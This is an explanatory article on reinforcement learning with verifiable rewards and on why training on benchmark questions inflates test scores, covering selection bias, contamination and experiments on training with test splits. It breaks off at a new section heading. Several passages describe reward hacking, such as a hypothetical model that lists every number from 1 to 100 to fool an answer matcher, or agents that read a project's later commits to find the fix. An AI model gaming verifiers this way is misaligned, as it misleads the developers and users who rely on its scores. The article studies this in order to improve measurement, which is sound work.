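# Why a benchmark used as a training reward cannot also be the final report: separating training and evaluation in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

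## What is a verifiable reward, and how does a benchmark come to be used as one?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer program can check. The model attempts a task several times, the program accepts or rejects each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Developers first applied the method mainly to mathematics and programming, where checking an answer takes far less work than producing one. A benchmark, the usual tool for comparing language models, similarly consists of a fixed set of tasks and a program that marks the answers. A developer can therefore train on a benchmark as easily as test on it, but using the same benchmark for both causes problems.

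The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, which details how they trained an openly documented family of models. They started from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second neural network, the reward model, learns from human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. They kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a function v(x, y), which takes a prompt x and the model's response y and returns a fixed reward α if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. (They set α to 10 after some pilot runs; most later work uses 1.) They acknowledged that other groups had already rewarded correct answers in mathematics alone or trained on feedback from running code. Their contribution was to cover several evaluations at once and to make the method one stage in training a general-purpose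 model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats that stage as a precursor of the reasoning models that followed.

The checking program is called the verifier. For a mathematics problem, it may only extract the last number from a response and compare it with a stored answer. For a programming problem, it runs the submitted code against unit tests, which are small programs that call the code and compare its output with the expected output. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts any automatically checkable signal as a verifiable reward, including a check that a cited document supports a claim. People usually call the same kind of program a grader when it scores a benchmark.

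A verifier can accept a wrong attempt, which is called a false positive. A model in training may learn to produce such attempts regularly. This is one form of reward hacking, which means getting the verifier's acceptance without doing the intended task. Learned reward models can be exploited in the same way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, gives this as a reason for using fixed rules instead of a neural reward model on reasoning tasks.

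### One training step

The policy is the model, treated as a probability distribution over all possible responses to a given question. A rollout is one complete response sampled from that distribution.

Much of the work on RLVR uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced using rewards from a learned model. *DeepSeek-R1* later combined GRPO with rule-based verifiers. Lambert and colleagues used an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). To estimate whether an attempt was better than expected, PPO trains an extra network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. GRPO drops that network and compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same question.

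*Reasoning or Memorization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a question from MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems: for how many positive integers n > 1 is 2^24 a perfect nth power? The stored answer is 7. One step of training on this question works as follows.

The policy generates a group of rollouts, say eight. Because sampling is random, they differ in their reasoning and often in their answers. The verifier extracts each final answer and compares it with 7. If three match and five do not, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

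The algorithm next computes an advantage for every rollout, its reward relative to the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The mean here is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each accepted rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. The group's advantages sum to zero. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight gives 0.518, which shrinks the advantages to about +1.21 and −0.72. The size of the reward doesn't affect the advantages, because a reward of 10 instead of 1 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 10.

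The last step is to update the weights. Every token (word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, and the algorithm changes the weights to raise the probability of the tokens in the three accepted rollouts and lower it for the five rejected ones. To limit the change, the algorithm tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability when the rollout was sampled, and stops rewarding further movement once the ratio leaves a set band around 1. It also applies a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from a reference copy of the model. Because the verifier checks only the final answer, a rollout that reached 7 by a lucky guess gets the same advantage on every token as one that reached it by counting the divisors of 24.

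When rewards are 1 or 0, the advantage depends only on p, the share of the group that the verifier accepts. It is √((1 − p)/p) for an accepted rollout and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a rejected one. In a group of eight, a single success has an advantage of +2.65, while each of seven successes has an advantage of +0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison. *RePO* (2025) identifies this limitation for questions that are too easy or too hard.

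Real runs repeat this step thousands of times. For R1-Zero, the model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts, and training ran for 10,400 steps, about 1.6 passes through the question set. Smaller sets get many more passes. In experiments on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, Lambert and colleagues went through its 7,473 training questions about 13 times. Later researchers have kept the loop of sampling, checking, comparing and updating but changed many of its details. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sorts their variants into changes to the update rule and changes to how rollouts are sampled and selected.

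The training loop does the same arithmetic whether a question comes from a published test, like the example above, or was written for training.

The benchmark score that developers most often publish is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the average reward over the training tasks estimates pass@1 on those tasks. Training on a benchmark's tasks therefore directly optimizes the model's pass@1 on that benchmark.

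A related score, pass@k, is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least one of k attempts, and it can be far higher. A model that solves a task with probability 0.375 per attempt will solve it at least once in eight independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.625^8, or about 0.98. Comparisons between models therefore need to use the same k. Tu and colleagues complain that reports often use a larger k for the model trained by RLVR than for the model it started from.

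### Why a benchmark fits the same slot

NIST, the US standards institute, describes AI evaluations as benchmarks of tasks combined with automatic grading functions. That description fits an RLVR training set equally well. Simple questions need only these two parts. Tasks for an agent, a model that takes many actions such as running commands or editing files, also need starting files, tools the agent may use, and a sandbox, which is a closed-off computer where its actions do no harm. Together with the verifier, these make up the environment.

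In a typical coding task, the environment holds a software project at a particular point in its history, with a bug in it. The agent edits the code and the verifier runs the project's tests. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, use this as an example of a training environment and liken its tasks to those of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They say any environment can be used for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking, or to produce successful attempts for a model to imitate. Reinforcement learning uses the test results to change the model's weights, while benchmarking reports them in a table.

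Software has made it trivial to switch a benchmark from evaluation to training. Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public hub for environments, writes that training environments and agent evaluations are "basically the same thing": a dataset, a harness (the code that connects the model to its tools) and scoring rules. Its library, *Verifiers*, packages those parts once for both purposes. Harbor, a framework from the creators of the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench, is the official way to run version 2.0 of that benchmark, and the Harbor Framework Team (2026) also advertises it for generating rollouts for reinforcement learning. Sharing software in this way is sensible engineering, but it leaves no technical barrier to training on a published test.

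Developers have a motive to use an existing benchmark as a training reward because new tasks are expensive. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a single task at between $200 and $2,000, with rare cases at $20,000. At the usual prices, a set of 500 would cost between $100,000 and $1 million. A faithful replica of a complex workplace application can cost around $300,000 before any tasks are written for it. Much of the effort goes into the verifier, since the first version seldom resists reward hacking, and one founder spoke of "many many iterations". Buying cheap tasks may not save money overall, because a developer also spends about $2,400 on computing power to train on each task, according to an estimate that Barber and Denain take from the environment company Mechanize.

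A public benchmark offers tasks on which somebody else has already done this work, and their difficulty may also suit training. Interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, and one would discard a task once the pass rate reached about 70 per cent. A benchmark that is difficult but not impossible for current models will contain many tasks in that range. One interviewee thought that the people best at building training tasks are probably those who create widely used benchmarks. Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks.

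### Training, development and sealed test sets

Whether a set of tasks can still serve as a test depends on what its results have influenced. Training uses the verifier's results on the training set to change the model's weights. People use results on a development set to choose which checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) to release, which data to include, and which settings to use, but those results don't change the weights. Results on a sealed test set influence neither the weights nor people's choices before the final report.

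*Tülu 3* used a training set, development sets and a sealed test. Lambert and colleagues trained with RLVR on the training questions of GSM8K and of MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500, and on about 15,000 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as a constraint on the answer's form. During the final run of their smaller model, they evaluated it every 100 steps and chose the checkpoint with the best overall performance on MATH and on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions. That made the two benchmarks development sets, although no evaluation question was meant to enter the training data. The team did not look at scores on an "unseen" suite of seven other benchmarks while developing the models, so the suite was a sealed test for that project.

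Whether a set of questions counts as training, development or test data therefore depends much more on how a team uses it than on how the file is labeled. A benchmark's official test questions become a development set when a team uses them to pick a checkpoint, and a training set when the team uses the grades on the model's answers to update the model. One laboratory may hold out the same questions that another trains on.

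### Four degrees of overlap

Training and testing can overlap even when they use separate lists of questions. The table orders the kinds of overlap from the closest to one in which every question and every answer is new.

| What training shares with the reported test | Example |
|---|---|
| The same questions | Both ask for how many n > 1 the number 2^24 is a perfect nth power. |
| Reworded questions | Training asks how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2^24 the nth power of an integer. |
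| The same verifier or templates, with new questions | Training asks about 3^36, where the answer is 8, and one answer matcher marks both. |
| An environment with the same leak, with new questions | Training and test use different bugs in different projects, but each project's version history still contains the later repair. |

The first two rows are cases of contamination, which means that test questions, answers or close copies appear at some stage of training. Contamination can happen long before reinforcement learning begins, when a model learns from web pages that contain a benchmark and its solutions.

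*Tülu 3* is an example of the third row, and the paper discloses this. For GSM8K, *Tülu 3* put the same worked examples before each training question as before each test question. For MATH, it judged training answers by the logic of its own evaluation. The model therefore practised the form of the test, including how to present an answer so that the matcher finds it, but on different questions. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the score is supposed to show skill at more problems of this type in this format or skill at mathematics generally.

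The shared element in the last row is a runtime leak, a way for an agent to find the reference solution while it is being tested. The table's example, a model that looks up future commits (later changes stored in a project's history), comes from one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. An agent that learned to search the history during training can do the same on a bug it has never seen, so replacing every question in the test would not fix the leak.

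Benchmark scores matter because people use them to predict how a model will do on tasks that neither it nor its developers have worked with. The question is how much each kind of overlap between training and evaluation weakens those predictions, and which elements (questions, verifiers, environments and development choices) a developer must keep separate for the predictions to be reliable.

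## Why does a test score stop being evidence once training has optimised it?

The questions in a benchmark are a sample from a much larger population, all the problems that its makers could have picked by the same procedure. Somebody who reports that a model solved 60 per cent of 500 mathematics problems is using that score to estimate p, the model's pass rate on the whole population. Each sampled question counts as 1 if the verifier accepts the model's attempt and 0 if it doesn't. If the model already existed when the makers drew the questions, each of these numbers has the expected value p, and so does their average. The score is then an unbiased estimate of p, which means that it can be wrong by chance but its errors average out to zero.

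The calculation fails if the model depends on the sample. When a developer uses results on these 500 questions to choose which model to report, the choice depends partly on which questions happened to be in the set, and the chosen model's score on them tends to be too high.

### Picking the best of a hundred checkpoints

The mildest way to break the independence is to test several checkpoints and report the best one. Suppose that training has stopped making progress, so that 100 saved checkpoints all have a true pass rate of 50 per cent. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error of each score (the typical size of its chance deviation) is

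√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/500) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. If the checkpoints' deviations are independent, the largest of the hundred lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. The winner will score about 55.6 per cent, an overstatement of 5.6 points, although it is no better than the other 99. On 500 fresh questions its expected score is 50 per cent again.

This bias grows slowly with the number of checkpoints. The best score among 10 checkpoints is about 3.4 points too high, and the best among 1,000 is about 7.2 points too high. The bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions, so with 10,000 questions the best of 100 is about 1.3 points too high. Running every checkpoint several times on each question removes only part of the bias, because it averages out the randomness in the model's responses but not the chance involved in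 which questions are in the test.

Real checkpoints from one training run are far from independent, because they share most of what they have learned and fail on many of the same questions. Two independent checkpoints with a pass rate of 50 per cent would agree (both right or both wrong) on half the questions. If every pair agrees on 90 per cent instead, the correlation between their results is 0.8, and the overstatement shrinks by a factor of √(1 − 0.8) ≈ 0.45, to about 2.5 points. Such agreement is common. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, and found that pairs agreed on 85 per cent of the images on average, against 62 per cent if their errors had been independent. Differences in true quality reduce the bias further, because the top score then partly reflects real ability.

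Using test results to build the next model can inflate the score much more than using them to choose among finished models. Suppose a developer fills in 100 answer sheets for a test of 500 yes-or-no questions by flipping coins. The developer scores every sheet, reverses all the answers on any sheet that scored below half, and then answers each question by a majority vote of the sheets. After the reversals, each sheet scores about 51.8 per cent on average. The vote combines these small advantages and scores about 64 per cent on average, even though the sheets contain no knowledge. On questions outside the test, a vote of coin flips would be right only half the time on average.

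For k models chosen without looking at a test of n questions, Mania and colleagues put the largest error in the test scores on the order of √(log k / n). A simple strategy that combines models according to their test results can raise that error to the order of √(k / n), which grows much faster with k.

### Why training on the questions is stronger than selection

In the example with 100 checkpoints, the developer can only choose a model that already exists. Identifying one of 100 takes less than seven bits of information, and nothing else about the test reaches the final model. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do machine-learning research, describes Arora and Zhang's proposal to estimate overfitting by measuring information in this way. They ask how much information it takes to describe a model to a referee who knows the field but nothing that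 could have leaked from reuse of the test. If a short description is enough, the model can't have adapted much to individual test questions.

RLVR on the test questions gives the model far more information about the test. With 16 rollouts for each of 500 questions, the verifier returns 8,000 verdicts in a single pass, each on a specific response to a specific question. A model with billions of weights can easily store 500 answers.

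This happens more slowly in RLVR because the model never sees the stored answer, only whether its own answer matched, and it learns nothing from a question on which every rollout fails. But repeated attempts make a lucky guess likely. Suppose the model guesses the stored answer to a question 1 per cent of the time. Thirteen passes, as in the GSM8K experiments of Lambert and colleagues, make 208 attempts at 16 rollouts each, and the chance of at least one match is about 88 per cent. A single success in a group of 16 rollouts gets an advantage of √15 ≈ +3.9, which strongly reinforces an answer that the model reached without solving the problem.

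Ordinary supervised training, which does show the model the correct answers, gives an upper limit for the effect. As a sanity check, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained models directly on their test data. Every architecture reached 100 per cent on two image benchmarks and between 98.9 and 100 per cent on three language tasks. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) did the same with BART, a small and dated language model. One version scored 92.0 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on the comparison leaderboard, scored 80.9. Another version scored 99.9 against 75.7 on a set of legal tasks, but that result is no reason to prefer BART as a legal assistant.

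A score is evidence of skill to the extent that a skilled model is more likely to get it than an unskilled one. Suppose a model scores 95 per cent on questions it trained on. A model that had learned to solve problems of this type would score about 95, and so would a model that had memorised the answers. The training may well have produced real skill, and the 95 may even be accurate, but nobody can tell from the score alone.

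### Three gaps between a score and success in use

A score can mislead even when no questions were memorised. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) split the difference between an old and a new test score into three parts: adaptation to the old test, differences between the populations the two tests were drawn from, and sampling error. They could treat each image's label as correct, but when a program marks a language model's answers, the split also needs a term for the program's mistakes.

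Take the reported score and subtract the share of tasks that the model gets right in real use. The difference is the sum of three gaps, here with made-up figures in percentage points:

| Gap | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sample gap | Accepted on this test set, minus accepted on the population it came from | 80 − 65 = 15 |
| Verifier gap | Accepted on that population, minus correct on that population | 65 − 58 = 7 |
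| Transfer gap | Correct on that population, minus correct in real use | 58 − 45 = 13 |

The intermediate terms cancel, so the gaps add up to 80 − 45 = 35 points. Any gap can be negative. For example, a verifier that rejects many correct answers because of their formatting produces a negative verifier gap, which can hide a positive sample gap of the same size.

The selection bias in the checkpoint example and the memorised answers are both part of the sample gap. Testing on new questions from the same population removes this gap, provided that nobody has trained or selected on them. In the made-up example, the developer who writes 500 such questions will see the score fall from 80 to about 65, which is still 20 points too high.

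Testing on new questions does not remove the verifier gap, which is the share of attempts that are wrong but accepted minus the share that are right but rejected. Both shares depend on the verifier and on how the model behaves. For example, if an answer matcher accepts any response containing the stored number, a model might learn in training to end every response with a list of all the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The matcher would then accept nearly every response to a question whose answer lies in that range, whether the question was new or from the training set. A developer who compared the two scores would find no drop and might mistake the trick's success on new questions for an ability to solve them. To find the problem, the developer would have to mark some attempts differently, with a stricter matcher or by reading them.

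Training also tends to widen the verifier gap. A wrong attempt that the verifier accepts gets the same advantage as a correct one, so training favours the correct one only if it is easier to produce.

The transfer gap would remain even with a perfect verifier, because a test usually covers a narrower range of tasks than the work people want done. Tu and colleagues cite a benchmark of 58 output constraints outside the usual training range. Results on it showed that models overfit to the small set of checkable constraints they had practised and struggled with unfamiliar ones, although RLVR did improve their performance on new constraints.

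People often describe this problem with Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, mentions the law among critics' arguments against benchmarks. RLVR optimises the verifier's acceptance rate on the training tasks. Before training, that rate may be a good guide to acceptance on similar tasks, correctness and usefulness, because the four usually rise and fall together. Training reinforces whatever behaviours in the rollouts raise the acceptance rate, and only some of those behaviours raise the other three as well.

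### Ten years of reuse with little harm

The best evidence suggests that most of the popular test sets in machine learning have held up well, even though thousands of researchers have tuned their models against them, often for a decade. This is surprising if selection on a test set biases its scores, because these benchmarks should then have become unreliable long ago.

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They ran a wide range of published classifiers on the old and new images. Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. At first sight, this looks like the decay that theory predicts.

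The pattern across models suggests that researchers had not been fitting their models to the old test images. If they had, the later models, which had more time to adapt, should have gained more on the old images than on the new ones. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. Each point of improvement on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 points on the new one, and on ImageNet the ratio was about 1.1. The ranking of the models barely changed, and the best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points on the new test, while a method that predates modern networks lost 12.5.

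Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to slightly harder images. Paid workers had picked out the photographs that showed a given object, and accuracy depended heavily on the share of workers who picked each image. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average when the new ImageNet test matched the original on this share, but rose by 2.1 points when the new test used the images that the most workers had picked. The labels were correct in both versions. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) later found a flaw in the matching. A handful of workers can give only a rough estimate of an image's share, and choosing images by this noisy estimate biased the new set. That criticism makes adaptation an even less likely cause of the drop. It also shows that two populations can differ greatly when nobody has optimized anything, which is a reason to interpret the transfer gap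 cautiously.

As its authors say, the experiment does not rule out that reuse could have inflated all the models' scores by roughly the same amount, in which case the later models would show no extra drop. Ruling that out requires a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first.

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, has produced many such pairs. It divides each competition's test set into a public part, whose score entrants see after every submission, and a private part, whose score stays hidden until the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 that used plain accuracy, the average difference was mostly within 2 points and was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, all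 with either very small test sets (one public set had 90 examples) or splits that were not properly random. Roelofs and colleagues report that entrants in some of the outliers had exploited the difference between the two parts.

They did find traces of adaptation among the leading entries. In three of the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, large gaps between public and private scores were clearly more common among the top tenth than chance would explain, but the effect was only about 1 point, even where entrants had made more than 24,000 submissions. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later history of the platform, also finds that the two scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

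In a controlled experiment, Fregonara and colleagues compared choosing the best setting on the test set with choosing it on separate validation data. They trained 36,000 models on five small benchmarks, trying 30 random settings at a time. Choosing on the test set inflated the score by a statistically significant amount on every benchmark. But in 48 per cent of the runs on CIFAR-10 it brought no gain, nearly always because both methods had picked the same setting. In 20 of the 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark in their main text, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings hardly changed as long as every model got the same treatment. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they disclose it.

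That conclusion may understate the problem when models have similar scores. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* cites older work by Cawley and Talbot in which overfitting during model selection was about as large as the differences between the learning algorithms being compared. A bias of 1 point matters little when judging whether a model is roughly competent, but it can determine which of two models ranks higher.

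### Does this carry over to direct reward?

The reassuring results apply fairly directly to a developer who trains on separate data and occasionally checks a benchmark to choose a checkpoint. However, Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, and MATH-500 has only 500. With that few questions, selection alone could plausibly inflate the score by a few points, by the arithmetic above.

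The ImageNet and Kaggle studies provide much weaker evidence about a developer who uses the test questions as rewards. In those studies, test results affected the models only through researchers, who saw a score, changed a setting or a design, and then trained the next model on other data. A Kaggle entrant received one score for a whole file of predictions, and the most popular accuracy competition produced about 35,000 such scores across all entrants. The RLVR run with 500 questions, 16 rollouts per question and 13 passes would produce 104,000 verdicts, each on a specific response to a specific question.

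Researchers' explanations for why ordinary test reuse has only mild effects also mostly fail when a model trains on the test. Recht and colleagues suggest that the standard workflow produces only a limited range of models, because each must come from the same kind of training on a fixed training set. That limit disappears when the test questions are themselves the training set. Mania and colleagues point to the similarity between models, which makes it unlikely that one scores much higher than the rest by luck. But a model that trains on the test doesn't rely on luck, and each checkpoint can closely resemble the one before while the series moves towards the stored answers.

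Blum and Hardt gave another explanation in connection with *The Ladder* (2015), their method for running a leaderboard. Researchers who respond only to clear improvements on the previous best extract little information from a test, whereas RLVR also extracts information from failures. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* reports that tests with many possible answers are harder to overfit by reuse, and this protection partly survives in RLVR. A model has to produce the right answer before it can be rewarded for it, and a four-digit number is much harder to guess than one of four options.

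The protection can weaken quickly when feedback becomes more detailed. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies benchmarks that score models on several tasks, so that different weightings of the tasks produce different winners. For a fixed number of tasks, the test size needed for reliable results grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But once the number of tasks grows in proportion to that logarithm, the required size grows with the square root of the number of submissions, which is as bad as in the general adaptive case.

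They also simulated an attack on four benchmarks for language models. The attacker submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two existing models, then combined the rules by majority vote, as with the coin-flip sheets above. In one condition, the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. In the other, it saw the task-by-task scores of any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. The gap between scores on the reused and held-out questions, measured at the 90th percentile of trials and averaged over the benchmarks, was 4.1 points with overall records and 8.4 points with task scores. The attacker came first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones in 49 per cent of trials with overall records and 95 per cent with task scores.

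This was a deliberate attack, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Their task scores are still much coarser than the feedback in RLVR, which comes question by question. The Kaggle results therefore don't show that direct training on a benchmark is mostly harmless. How much such training inflates a score depends on the model and the questions, and only experiments with reinforcement learning can measure it.

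*BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of reward hacking by AI agents, distinguishes leakage through related examples on both sides of the split, through near-duplicates, and through repeated queries to the evaluator. Selecting checkpoints on a held-out benchmark leaks information only through repeated queries. Training on the benchmark with its own verifier also puts the same examples on both sides of the split, and it queries the evaluator thousands of times.

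### Practising the task without seeing the questions

Developers can also prepare a model for a benchmark without training on its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task, and they don't regard it as malpractice. It includes adding question-and-answer data to a model's early training, or choosing the training data by how well small trial models score on the benchmark.

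Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 language models on MMLU and GSM8K, adjusting for the computing power used to train each. Models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice examples from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the apparent progress per unit of computing power had come from practice at the type of task.

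Memorised test questions could have produced the same initial advantage, so the researchers looked for a way to distinguish memorisation from practice at multiple-choice questions. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which of several possible answers the model finds most likely, without listing them as options. Newer models had no real advantage there. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, in the style of MMLU, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers scored it without listing the options. Practice at multiple-choice questions would explain an advantage that depends on the format, but memorised answers would not easily explain it. The evidence is indirect, since the training data of most of these models is secret, and it doesn't rule out that some of them had seen test questions.

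Practice at the task creates a transfer gap. People usually read an MMLU score to learn how much a model knows, but part of the score reflects how well the model handles lettered options, which matters little to somebody who asks it a question in their own words. Practice does not affect the sample gap, because a model that has become good at multiple-choice questions will do equally well on new ones from the same source.

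The two kinds of training also call for different remedies. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers responded by letting everybody train at altitude. Similarly, giving every model the same practice before the test makes the comparison fair again. This would not work with the test questions themselves, because every model would score near 100 per cent, as in the sanity check by Fregonara and colleagues, and the scores would no longer distinguish between them.

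## How much does reinforcement learning on test questions raise the score?

RLVR often raises a model's benchmark score even when the training questions come from somewhere else. The distortion from training on the test questions is therefore only the rise beyond what the same amount of training on other questions of the same kind would have produced. The most direct comparison found almost no extra rise, but other experiments show that a model can learn the stored answer to a particular question from a verifier's verdicts.

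### Training on the test split

Many academic benchmarks have an official training split as well as a test split. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train one copy of a model on each split, then compared the two copies on the test split. They used the versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. The benchmarks included MATH, GSM8K, HeadQA (multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical exams) and DeepScaler (about 40,000 mathematics problems, many from competitions).

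They call the copy trained on the test split the Oracle, and they define the Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) as

OPG = (Oracle's score − score of the copy trained on the training split) / Oracle's score.

An OPG of 10 per cent would mean that a tenth of the Oracle's score came from training on the test questions. The table gives the results, averaged over ten evaluation runs.

| Benchmark | Model | Before RLVR | RLVR on training split | RLVR on test split | OPG |
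|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.2 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 0.00% |
| MATH | 7B | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 3B | 83.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 1.07% |
| GSM8K | 7B | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 33.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 | −0.77% |
| DeepScaler | 7B | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 3B | 55.0 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 0.49% |
| HeadQA | 7B | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53% |

The Oracle never led by as much as 1 point. Chen and colleagues then tried DAPO (a variant of GRPO), Llama-3-8B (a model from Meta) and three more benchmarks, on questions about several documents, medicine and logic. The Oracle led in all twelve of these comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.95 points, so the advantage is probably real but very small. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the reference model, its lead on MATH reached 1.2 points.

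The same comparison with supervised training gave gaps of 5 to 36 per cent. On MATH, the 7B model scored 64.2 after supervised training on the test split and 42.0 after training on worked solutions to the training split, but it had scored 68.8 before any training. In seven of the eight cases, the supervised Oracle did no better than the model before training. The large supervised gaps therefore mostly show that training on the test split lowered scores less than training on the training split did. Fregonara and colleagues found that supervised training on test data can push scores close to 100 per cent, so these runs evidently stopped far short of memorising the test. They used batches of 512 examples and five passes, which allows only about 15 updates on the roughly 1,300 test questions of GSM8K.

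### Weak benchmarks or too little repetition?

Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer be used to distinguish generalisation from pattern matching, because training on the test questions gives no advantage. They suspect that the training and test splits are so similar that training on one teaches a model everything it could learn from the other. It is also possible that their models retained very little about any individual question.

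The DeepScaler results favour the second explanation. The 7B Oracle scored 42.6 per cent, so it could have gained another 57 points by memorising answers. Similarity between the splits might explain why the other copy scored about as well as the Oracle, but not why the Oracle failed most of the questions it had trained on. The Oracle's score is clearly not an upper bound on what memorisation can achieve, although Chen and colleagues treat it as one.

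The model attempted each question only 25 times, five in each of five passes. If it had a 1 per cent chance of guessing a stored answer on each attempt, it had about a 22 per cent chance of being rewarded at least once. On multiple-choice questions, 25 random picks among five options would include the right one more than 99 per cent of the time, although a model that is confident in a wrong option won't pick at random. Yet the Oracle's advantage on HeadQA was also tiny, so a few rewarded guesses don't seem to be enough to make the model memorise an answer.

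Some real training runs repeat questions about as little. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, made about 26 attempts per question. Chen and colleagues' result may be a fair guide to what happens when test questions end up in a large training set of that kind, but it tells us little about a developer who trains on 500 benchmark questions for many passes.

Their stress tests hint that the gap can be larger on hard questions. They had another language model sort MATH problems into five difficulty levels and trained a separate copy of each model on each level. The 7B copy trained on the hardest level scored 64.0 per cent on its own training questions, against 52.0 for the untrained model and an average of 54.9 for the copies trained on easier levels. On new questions of the hardest level, a copy trained in the same way scored 52.5, against 50.0 for the untrained model. Averaged over the five levels,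 RLVR raised the 7B model's score by 6.1 points on the questions it was trained on and by 2.0 points on new ones at the same level.

The 3B model showed the opposite pattern, gaining an average of 4.1 points on practised questions and 8.5 on new ones. The scores on new questions move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 questions per level and a standard error of almost 8 points for a score near 50. Chen and colleagues also chose the checkpoints for this comparison using scores on the same new questions, which biases those scores upwards. The effect hinted at by the 7B model is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

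Chen and colleagues ran two further tests of the transfer gap. In the first, they trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five sets of 80 problems that were progressively less similar in content. The 7B model gained 7.25 points on the closest set and lost 2.5 on the most distant, while the 3B model gained 2.25 and lost 3.75. The second test changed the rules of mathematics. In one problem, subtraction came before multiplication, and the model had to find the value of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. Under that rule the answer is 3, but the model used the ordinary order and answered 1. The 7B model trained on MATH scored 74.8 per cent on standard problems and 41.2 per cent on altered ones. Chen and colleagues give no score for the untrained model on the altered problems, so it is unclear whether RLVR contributed to the failure.

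### A single question, a million attempts

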